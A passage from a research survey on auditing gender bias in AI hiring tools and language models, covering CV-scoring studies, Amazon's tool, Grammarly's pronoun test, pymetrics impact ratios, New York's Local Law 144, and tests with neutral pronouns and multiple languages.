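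A model can recommend women for lower-paying jobs without recommending fewer women. Suppose there are ten jobs paying $20,000 and ten paying $40,000, and a model picks women for six of the lower-paying jobs and four of the higher-paying ones. Women and men each get ten jobs, so the selection rates are equal. But the women's jobs pay $28,000 on average and the men's $32,000. An auditor has to compare the pay as well as count the offers to find the difference.

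| Study | Models | Task | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating inequality?* | Six, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Score CVs | Almost no average gap, opposite gaps by occupation |
| *Automating inequality?* | The same six | Recommend pay | 1.6% lower |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o | Score CVs | Higher scores |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Chosen 56.9% of the time |
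| Rozado | 22 | Score single CVs | Negligibly higher scores |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4o | Score single CVs | 0.162 points higher out of 10 |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Mid-sized open-source models | Choose between two applicants | Recommended for lower-paid jobs |

### Why the results disagree

Carrasco Farré suggests that cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and it probably does explain some of the disagreement. In an audit of ChatGPT that Rozado cites, Lippens (2024) also found gender bias in jobs atypical for the applicant's gender. But cancellation cannot explain Rozado's own result, because the models favoured women across all 70 professions.

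The Japanese results do not fit the pattern either. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested applications for finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse, and women had an advantage in all four jobs. The advantage was smallest for nurses and slightly larger in finance than in healthcare. But models trained largely on English text may reflect American workplaces more than Japanese ones, and in the United States doctors and finance managers are far less male-dominated than the occupations in which the Bocconi team found the penalty.

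The form of the task matters as well, and here the evidence is good because Rozado varied it while using the same CVs and models. The preference that was plain in paired choices almost disappeared when the models scored one CV at a time. The two results are compatible. Suppose that a model has an underlying score for each CV, that the difference between two CVs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that a woman's name adds a bonus of δ. Leaving the effect of position aside:

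P(woman chosen) = Φ(δ / σ)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. For a probability of 56.9%, δ/σ must be about 0.17. If σ is one point on a ten-point scale, the bonus is 0.17 points, which is close to the gap in Japan. Researchers can disagree about whether a gap of that size is negligible or significant, and an employer who has the model choose between applicants will notice it more than one who reads their scores.

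The way an audit indicates gender can reverse its result. Antipov reports that when the Bocconi team used names instead of stating the applicant's gender, five of the six models still recommended less pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. In Rozado's experiment, adding a gender field to CVs that already had names strengthened the preference for women. Results from an audit that uses only names may therefore not apply to forms that ask applicants to select "male" or "female".

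The audits disagree partly because they tested different models. GPT-4o favoured women in both the JobFair benchmark and Hoffstedde and colleagues' test, even though the two used different languages and CV formats. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to remove bias after the main training may have caused the preference for women. This would fit the weaker or opposite results in some open-source models. Comparing the same model before and after that later training would test the hypothesis directly.

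It also fits poorly with *Automating inequality?*, which found that recent models from large developers disadvantage women in male-dominated jobs. The Bocconi team's results have changed over time. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), a summary of an earlier version of the work, reported that the models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. The average gap in scores has since nearly disappeared, but the occupational pattern remains. Newer models are the most likely reason, although the team may also have changed the test.

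Prompt differences seem to explain less, at least when the difference is an instruction to be fair. In the Japanese study, the models were told to ignore name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap, measured in standard deviations of the paired differences, fell from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the bias. The job description may matter more. In a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi, which Hoffstedde and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates reproduced the gendered language of the advertisements.

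### Names in place of pronouns

Most CVs contain no third-person pronouns, because applicants write "Led a team of six" rather than "She led a team of six". A test that swaps only pronouns leaves such a CV unchanged, so a pass provides no evidence about gender bias. Third-person pronouns are common in reference letters and recruiters' notes, so a test of a hiring system has to include those documents to measure the effect of pronouns.

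Some applicants put "she/her" or "he/him" after their names. When Rozado added matching pronouns to one candidate in each pair, that candidate's chances rose slightly. Pronouns of either gender had this effect, so the models were apparently reacting to the presence of pronouns. A tester who added "she/her" to the women's CVs and left the men's unchanged would mistake this for a preference for women. Employers may also infer more than gender from stated pronouns, a possibility reflected in the title of a planned CV audit, *Nonbinary hiring discrimination and the politicization of pronouns* (2023).

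Names can be swapped on any CV, but they also suggest race, age and social background. Hoffstedde and colleagues limited this problem by choosing names strongly associated with one gender, matching women's and men's names by how common they were, and giving every candidate the surname Sato. They also used 12 pairs of names, which keeps one unusual name from determining the result but does not replace a paraphrase baseline.

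The researchers then used a filter to replace every name with the same placeholder, and the difference between women and men nearly disappeared. Only the name distinguished the two versions, so this result was inevitable and does not show that anonymous CVs are free of gender bias. The redacted CVs also triggered GPT-4o's safety system, and the model refused to rate 42% of them.

### What a fixed CV leaves out

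An audit that changes only the gender signal on a CV, such as the name, misses every other effect of gender on the application. Suppose a woman has a three-year gap in her employment history because she was caring for children. A model that deducts points for the gap will deduct the same number if her CV carries a man's name, so the audit will find no bias, even if far more women than men have such gaps and the gaps matter little to the job.

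Software used to write CVs may add gender differences before an employer's model scores them. In a study in *Nature* described by Stanford (2025), ChatGPT wrote CVs from the same initial information for women and men, and portrayed the women as younger and less experienced. It also gave older men higher ratings. If applicants write their CVs with such a tool, a swap test of the employer's model will miss this difference in experience, because the test changes only the gendered words in the finished CV.

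Audits with invented applicants also have no record of who would have been good at the job. They can show that a model scores women 0.162 points higher, but not whether either score was right, so they cannot measure a true-positive-rate gap. The researcher also decides how many women apply for each job and with what qualifications. A real employer's selection rates depend on who applies and whether recruiters follow the model's ranking, so measuring them requires records from actual hiring.

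## Evidence from systems in use

Records from actual hiring show who applied, what they wrote and whom the software recommended, but not why it recommended them. Applicants' gender is not randomly assigned, so if a tool recommends fewer women, the cause may be the tool, differences between male and female applicants' careers, or differences in who chose to apply. Companies rarely release such records, and the best-known case became public only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

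### Amazon's CV-screening tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Amazon had received those CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

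By 2015, the company had realised that the tool was not treating women and men alike when rating candidates for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

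A pronoun swap would have missed all of this, and even a wider gender-swap test would not have detected it reliably. Such a test could change "women's chess club captain" to "men's chess club captain", but a man would normally write just "chess club captain". A women's college has no obvious male equivalent, and few testers would think to change "executed".

Amazon's engineers edited the models to make them neutral to the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Chen and colleagues later saw this happen in occupation classifiers, where gaps remained after they had turned off the gendered words.

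Checking the vocabulary word by word might not have helped either. Suppose that 200 ordinary terms each appear on 12% of men's CVs and 10% of women's, and that each adds 0.05 stars. Men then score higher on average by:

200 × (0.12 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 0.2 stars

Each term contributes only 0.001 stars to the gap, so an engineer who looked at any one of them would see nothing worth removing.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of what a model can learn from past CVs, but Dastin gives no selection rates, so it does not show how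 many women the tool harmed.

### Grammarly's test of its own autocorrect

Grammarly's *Earnings for earrings*, a post updated in March 2022, gives figures for a pronoun test on the company's own autocorrect feature, which replaces misspelled words without asking the user. The feature chooses one correction from several candidates, so a tester can treat it as a classifier.

The developers put pronouns and misspelled words into templates such as "It's [pronoun] [noun]". They used about 70,000 misspellings, chosen so that more than one correction was plausible. These are some of the results:

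| Sentence | With "his" or "him" | With "her" | With "their" or "them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's ___ booke | book | bloke | booze |
| It's ___ babana | banana | banana | banana |
| Let ___ leae | leave | lease | no correction |
| Let ___ tsate | state | state | taste |

The main measure was a flip rate, the share of cases in which the male and female pronouns led to different corrections. It started at 7%. The last sentence in the table passes by this measure, although "them" changes the result.

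When the developers examined the failures, they found that many of the corrections were poor. The program was choosing common words that people were unlikely to have mistyped in that way. Giving it more information, including the keyboard layout, and fixing some unrelated bugs cut the flip rate by roughly a factor of ten and made the corrections more accurate. Most of the original 7% therefore probably came from a weak spelling corrector whose output could change with any small change to the input, rather than from a stereotype. A paraphrase baseline could have shown this at the start.

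The developers then added gender-swapped sentences to the training data. They also had the program calculate the probability of each correction once for each gender and combine the results. Finally, they fixed an error in how the program classified the grammatical roles of "her" and "his". After all three changes, the flip rate had fallen by 98%, which would take it from 7% to about 0.14%.

Combining the probabilities makes the test easy to pass, but it can make errors less equal. Suppose someone types "earings", which could mean "earrings" or "earnings", and the program averages the two sets of probabilities. The figures are invented.

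| | After "her" | After "his" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "earrings" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "earnings" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The program now chooses "earnings" after either pronoun, so it passes. If the probabilities match what people write, the change raised its error rate from 30% to 70% in sentences with "her" and left it at 20% in those with "his". Grammarly does not report error rates for users' own sentences about women and men, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened.

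Grammarly warns that its tests can show the presence of bias but not its absence. It also found that seemingly unrelated changes to the code sometimes raised or lowered the bias figure significantly. A pass therefore applies only to the version the developers tested.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of hiring software in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examines game-based assessments rather than text. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Pronoun-swap tests don't apply to these games, but the study shows how much the result of a group comparison can depend on which applications the auditor combines.

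The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The classifier then scored each applicant, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend".

Bommasani and colleagues compared groups using the impact ratio:

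Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the four-fifths benchmark in EEOC guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant.

Across all the applications combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above 0.8. An earlier study by the company's researchers also combined the data and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny.

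The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

An invented example with women and men shows how this can happen:

| Position | Women recommended | Men recommended | Impact ratio for the less-selected group |
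|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 42 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.70 (women) |
| Care assistant | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 (men) |
| Both together | 102 of 200 | 102 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both positions fall below the benchmark, but the combined ratio is perfect. The Bocconi team found the same kind of cancellation in its audit of language models, but here it could hide a difference between real applicants.

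The pymetrics records, however, show little sign of adverse impact by gender. The overall rates were 55.1% for women and 55.7% for men. There was adverse impact on women in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and on men in one. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to those 17 positions. This is reassuring about pymetrics, which tries to remove bias from each model before use, but it provides little evidence about software that reads CVs.

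An audit by gender alone would still have missed a large adverse impact on Black women. Bommasani and colleagues found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on them. The figure for Black men was 35.4%, so the disparity seems to have much more to do with race than with gender. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because each group is compared with the most-selected combination of race and gender, which is a stricter standard.

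About half of the applicants did not state their gender, and the results for those who did may not apply to the rest. As in the CV audits, nobody can calculate a true-positive-rate gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, states that these tools "increase racial bias". The data do not establish an increase, because there is no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

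### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires group comparisons for some hiring software. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

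The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to edit a CV and run it again. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the procedure a disparate impact audit because disparate impact is the only type of bias it measures.

*Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, gives an example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), for an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. The rule sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below four-fifths and still comply, though this might invite a lawsuit.

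If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In another of the city's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median on a test of "culture fit", for a ratio of 0.82. But an employer with many applicants may interview only the top few percent. If women's scores are an eighth of a standard deviation lower, as in the earlier calculation for the simulated first screen, the ratio is about 0.91 at the median but 0.77 at a cutoff that only 5% of men pass. The auditor would report 0.91, even though the ratio for the employer's shortlist would be below the benchmark.

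The ratio of pass rates can also make a large difference in rejection rates look small. If a tool passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, but the tool rejects women ten times as often as men.

Bommasani and colleagues also note that in the city's first example, the vendor gives the auditor data from several employers, and the calculation appears to merge them all. Merging the data can hide disparities in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records show, so the researchers recommend that auditors calculate a ratio for each position.

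### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose two tools screen recruiters' notes about 100 women and 100 men. The first deducts points whenever the notes use "she". The second ignores pronouns but rewards the word "executed", which appears more often in the notes about men.

| Invented results | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women | Women whose result changes if "she" becomes "he" |
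|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts points for "she" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Rewards "executed" | 30 | 45 | 0.67 | 0 |

The tool that penalises "she" has a perfect impact ratio because the women in this example have stronger records. Without the penalty, it would have selected 60 women, ten more than it did, but a New York audit would not reveal this. The tool that rewards "executed" passes the swap test perfectly, but its impact ratio of 0.67 is well below the four-fifths threshold.

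Unlike the swap test, that low ratio gives the employer a reason to check whether "executed" is relevant to the job.

### Enforcement in New York and the delay in Europe

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues mention research showing that employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer has broken the law, doesn't use a tool the law covers, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

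Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

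Federal policy is moving the other way. When the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) proposed its audit rule, it described the calculations as consistent with the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, which appear to be the hiring guidelines the EEOC now plans to withdraw. Withdrawing them would not end the audits, because the city's rule has its own requirements. But Knappenberger reports that the Justice Department also argues, in its June opinion, that people who sue over a disparity must show that the employer's practice caused it, rather than an outside factor. An impact ratio alone cannot show this.

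In the European Union, the AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so its providers will have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) still gave that date in late August. However, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), a new regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their content. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the EU has only gained time.

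The Act requires providers to look for bias in their data, but it doesn't require an impact ratio or a swap test. A provider that used only the swap test could find no bias in the tool that gives higher scores for the word "executed".

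## Gender bias that a he-she classifier test does not measure

A pronoun-swap test compares the labels or scores a classifier gives to two versions of a text, one with "he" and one with "she". People who go by "they" appear in neither version. The language model behind the classifier may also be used to rewrite messages, give career advice or comment on a quarrel, and in these tasks gender can affect the wording of an answer as well as its verdict.

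### Adding a gender-neutral version

Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, added gender-neutral sentences to a test of hate-speech classifiers. They trained the classifiers on three collections of tweets, after a program had rewritten some of the gendered tweets in neutral language. Their test sentences came from templates such as "You are a [adjective] [person]", where [person] was "sister", "brother" or "sibling". The female, male and neutral versions each had 1,002 sentences, half of them abusive.

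Sobhani and colleagues' main measure was the probability, calculated across versions, that an abusive sentence scores higher than a harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the table, a low figure under "false alarms" means that harmless sentences of that version often scored higher than abusive sentences of the other two. A low figure under "missed abuse" means that abusive sentences of that version often scored lower than harmless sentences of the other two.

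| Training tweets | Version | False alarms | Missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | Female | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hate Speech | Male | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Hate Speech | Neutral | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Hate Speech and Offensive | Female | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Hate Speech and Offensive | Male | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Hate Speech and Offensive | Neutral | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Abusive Tweets | Female | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Abusive Tweets | Male | 0.99 | 0.98 |
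| Abusive Tweets | Neutral | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With the Hate Speech tweets, a harmless sentence about a woman scored higher than an abusive sentence about someone else 42% of the time. In the two collections where the versions clearly differed, the neutral figures were within 0.02 of the male ones. A he-she swap would have found the difference between women and men, but it could not have shown that the results for neutral and male sentences were similar.

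Sobhani and colleagues offer several explanations. Some neutral words, such as "nibling" for a niece or nephew, are rare. Others are the same as the male form, as when the rewriting program replaced "actress" with "actor". The researchers also found that most of the neutral nouns, including "child" and "parent", lay closer to "he" than to "she" in the classifiers' word embeddings. But "they" lay slightly closer to "she", so the embeddings do not explain the results for sentences with pronouns. A simpler possibility is that tweets labelled sexist often mention women, which would teach a classifier to associate female words, but not male or neutral ones, with sexism.

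The result is limited because the classifiers recognised fewer than half of the abusive test sentences, and nobody checked whether tweets that insulted women were still hateful after the rewriting. "Sibling" and "adult" can also describe anyone, so the test shows how the classifiers treat text that leaves gender out, which may differ from how they treat text about a non-binary person.

### Why "they" is hard to test

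Replacing "she" with "they" often requires changing the verb too. "She is a surgeon and has two children" becomes "They are a surgeon and have two children", which changes three words instead of one. A tester can avoid this by using the past tense, because "She trained in Leeds" needs only a new pronoun. "They" can also be plural, so when "She managed the nurses until they went on strike" becomes "They managed the nurses until they went on strike", a reader may no longer know who went on strike.

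Language models sometimes treat singular "they" as plural. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had two models rewrite short texts in a different style. One text about a new neighbour read, "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine." Gemini 2.0 Flash's humorous version changed Mr. Jackson to "the Jacksons". It also changed a single roofer to "these guys".

A classifier might change its output after a swap to "they" because it treats the pronoun as plural. This fault would still affect people who go by "they", but it would need a different remedy than if the classifier had learned to associate "they" with lower scores.

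Newer pronouns such as "xe" (with the forms "xem" and "xyr") have only one meaning, but are much rarer. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could reuse a pronoun they had just seen. For example, after a sentence that mentioned an accountant and "her stomach", the model had to fill the gap in "The accountant was asked about ___ charges". Two people who tried the task were right 99.8% of the time. The 37 model variants did best with "he", significantly worse with "she", and worse still with "they" and "xe".

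Rarity cannot be the only problem, because many models did better with "xe" than with "they". BERT-large chose correctly 78% of the time with "xe" and 60% with "they". Text-generating models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters did poorly with "xe", and many scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four pronouns. But the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose correctly 96% of the time with "xe". These models are all old now, and newer versions may do better.

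A model that can copy "xe" from the previous sentence may still fail to use it in a longer text. When Gautam and colleagues inserted one sentence about another person with a different pronoun, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points on average across all four pronouns. With five such sentences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right only 37% of the time.

A tester who swaps "she" for "xe" is testing both whether the classifier treats the person equally and whether it can read the word. One way to separate the two is to include texts with known answers and check whether the classifier makes more errors of both kinds on the "xe" versions, rejecting good candidates and accepting bad ones. If it makes both errors equally often, it probably has trouble reading the text.

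### Languages in which more words carry gender

In English, a gender swap leaves adjectives and verbs alone. In many other languages, they have to change as well. Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, translated the English Equity Evaluation Corpus, the set of template sentences about people and emotions, into Spanish and Arabic. These examples follow its templates, with the Arabic in Latin letters:

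| Language | About a man | About a woman | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | My father feels angry | My mother feels angry | Noun |
| Spanish | Mi padre se siente enojado | Mi madre se siente enojada | Noun and adjective |
| English | My father goes to the school | My mother goes to the school | Noun |
| Arabic | Walidi yadhhab ila al-madrasa | Walidati tadhhab ila al-madrasa | Noun and verb |

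Some Spanish sentences are unaffected. "Triste" (sad) has one form for both genders, and in "Ana found herself in a wonderful situation" the adjective agrees with "situation" rather than with Ana. Arabic required a separate set of templates for each gender. Even "I saw [person] in the market" has two versions, because the Arabic verb has an ending that means "him" or "her".

The extra changes matter most for simple classifiers, which treat "enojado" and "enojada" as two unrelated words. Câmara and colleagues trained five models per language to rate emotions in tweets, then used a regression to estimate how the gender of the person in a test sentence affected the rating. The table shows their estimates for anger in the two models that rely most directly on individual words. A plus sign means higher ratings for sentences about women.

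| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (weights individual words) | +0.001 to +0.002 | +0.031 | −0.029 |
| fastText (averages word embeddings) | −0.003 to −0.001 | +0.053 | −0.012 |

None of the English effects was statistically significant, while all the Spanish and Arabic ones were. Gendered word endings are a likely reason. If angry Spanish tweets in the training data contained "enojada" more often than "enojado", the model would give the feminine form more weight. However, the training tweets also differed between languages. The same two models also showed no significant gender effect for fear in Spanish, even though several of the fear adjectives change their endings too.

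A larger edit also needs a baseline of paraphrases that change more of the text, and it gives a text-editing program more chances to make a mistake. In the paper's appendix, the captions for the lists of masculine and feminine Arabic adjectives appear to be swapped. Fluent speakers checked the finished sentences, so the error probably did not affect the test, but the same mistake in a text-editing program would make much of an Arabic corpus ungrammatical.

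### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

Two well-known tests from 2018, WinoBias and Winogender, use pronouns to test coreference resolution. Kotek gives an example of this kind of test sentence in an account of the ProText project: "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with patients." "She" must refer to the physician, who is the one with patients. A model that links "she" to the secretary has probably relied on the stereotype that physicians are men and secretaries are women.

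Each sentence has two versions, one in which the stereotype points to the right answer and one in which it points to the wrong answer. The tester compares the model's accuracy on the two. If a model is right 90% of the time on the first and 70% on the second, the 20-point difference measures how much it relies on the stereotype. Winogender works similarly but pairs an occupation with another participant, such as an accountant with a taxpayer.

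Invariance tests and coreference tests can both use "he"/"she" swaps, but a coreference test has a known answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer for both pronouns passes an invariance test but loses points on WinoBias. A coreference score does not show how a classifier would rate the physician, so a model could identify the physician correctly every time and still give women physicians lower scores when it screens their CVs.

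The results also depend on the surrounding text. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) asked models to fill a gap in Winogender sentences with a masculine or feminine pronoun. The researchers then added a sentence before each one, in two versions that differed only in the gender of one pronoun. The added sentence made the choice of pronoun unstable in every model they tested. A model's score on isolated sentences may therefore be a poor guide to its choices in a longer document.

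### Rewrites that change a person's gender

ProText tests whether a model adds or changes gender when it edits a text. Kotek and colleagues commissioned 640 short English texts from 100 writers in Ireland, India and the United States. Each text refers to its main character by a name, job, title or family relationship, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun at all. The researchers call it gendering when the model adds a gendered pronoun that the original didn't have, and misgendering when it changes a person's gender. The model may always use "they" or no pronoun.

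The texts were designed for summaries as well as rewrites, but the results published so far cover only rewrites. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text in a journalistic style and in a humorous one. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", and their choices followed stereotypes. A nurse became "she", a doctor became "he", and people with neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker" became "he" more often than "she".

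The rates were highest for titles and family relationships. In one text that used "they" throughout for a Mrs. Thompson, GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. Kotek suggests that developers have focused on occupations because the established tests do, and that their fixes do not extend to other words. That may be right, but "Mrs." is a much stronger clue to gender than "nurse", and many human editors would have made the same change. Changing the pronoun for a nurse or a social worker is better evidence of a stereotype.

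Both models' outputs also contained assumptions about people outside the main design. In one text, Eli Thompson had cooked for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband". Errors of this broader kind affected 2.2% of the data.

A he-she swap would not reveal such errors, because both versions of the text contain a gendered pronoun, and the models did well when one was present. The errors can also affect a classifier that scores text prepared by another model. Suppose a recruiter's notes describe a candidate without pronouns, a language model summarises them, and a classifier scores the summary. The classifier might pass a swap test on the original notes only because they contain no pronouns to swap, and then receive summaries that describe every nurse as a woman.

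### Salary advice

Swapping gender can also change the advice a language model gives, a kind of output that classifiers don't produce. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked language models to help otherwise identical women and men negotiate a job offer. In an experiment with 6,000 open-ended questions, the user stated their gender, age and occupation. Stating that the user was male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

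A second experiment used 80,000 questions and signalled gender through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the narrowest, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Models also suggested lower pay for women when screening CVs.

The models also ranked 25 other items that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how closely each item fits a traditional caregiver or breadwinner role. The models' gender differences correlated strongly with those ratings, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.71.

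Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to individuals, because the users had said nothing about their preferences or families. Even if the models accurately predict what women and men tend to want, a woman who wants company shares gets worse advice. She is also unlikely to notice, because each suggestion is reasonable by itself and she never sees what the model would have told a man. The experiments did not test whether people follow the advice, and they covered only English and American jobs.

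### Judging the same misconduct

In another task, the disadvantage falls on men. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, built GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 stories in which the narrator admits to behaving badly and asks for an opinion. In one, a narrator who keeps bees with a partner has spent the money meant for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each story has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

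Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered both versions. Gemini 3 Pro then rated features of all the answers, including its own. The table gives the averages for male narrators minus the averages for female narrators, calculated from the published results.

| Feature of the answer | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | +3.3 | +1.2 |
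| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of text that corrects or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Full blame placed on the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of text that shows empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |

The right-hand column shows why a test that compares only one score can miss a difference in treatment. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the severity of the answers hardly depended on gender. GPT-5.4's answers had the same average severity for men and women, 2.42, but the model used more punitive words for men and devoted more of its answers to correcting them.

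The larger gaps in the stories about partners are harder to interpret because the researchers changed both partners' genders at once. A man with a girlfriend became a woman with a boyfriend, so the models may have responded to the gender of the person who was wronged. Adding same-sex couples would separate the two effects. In the public stories, only the narrator's gender changed, so the smaller gaps there are clearer evidence of a harsher standard for men.

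Physical danger cannot fully explain the harsher tone towards men, though some people might defend that tone because a violent man is, on average, more dangerous to a partner. The gaps in severity and punitive words were largest in stories about minor violence, which is consistent with that argument. But the gap in full blame was smallest in those stories, at 19 points, and reached 26 points in stories about invasions of privacy.

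Si and colleagues did not compare the swap with harmless rewording, but random instability would not explain why all ten models leaned the same way. The results barely changed when a different model did the rating, and three people who compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender mostly agreed with the automatic ratings.

### Gender clues that belong to nobody

A language model can also infer a person's gender from details that have nothing to do with that person. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", then asked for the person's likely gender. Shopping there is weak evidence of gender, while walking past is almost no evidence at all.

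When a sentence only placed a person near a concept associated with women, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a sentence about walking down the street. Across all 124 concepts, including male ones such as a hardware store, a nearby concept had 73% as much effect as one the person engaged with.

The researchers also measured how a concept changed the next word's probability in four models that had not been trained to follow instructions:

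Shift = ln[P(she) / P(he)] with the concept − ln[P(she) / P(he)] without it

They reversed the sign for male concepts so that a positive shift is always toward the stereotypical pronoun. The average shift was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept and 0.66 when the concept was only nearby. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotypical pronoun.

A pronoun-swap test changes only the pronouns, so a nearby cosmetics store appears in both versions and its effect cancels out. Unlike an ordinary proxy such as a women's college, the store does not describe the applicant. The CV of an accountant who worked for a cosmetics company might carry the same association, and a CV usually has no pronoun to correct it. Chen, West and Gonen used short sentences and asked directly about gender, so it is unclear how much such clues would affect a hiring score.

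### Bias inside the model and bias in its classifications

Researchers could do much less testing if one measurement of a language model predicted how all the classifiers built on it behave. They have looked for such a measurement in the model's internal representations. For word embeddings, they usually compare distances. If "nurse" lies closer to a set of female words than to a set of male words, the embeddings contain the stereotype.

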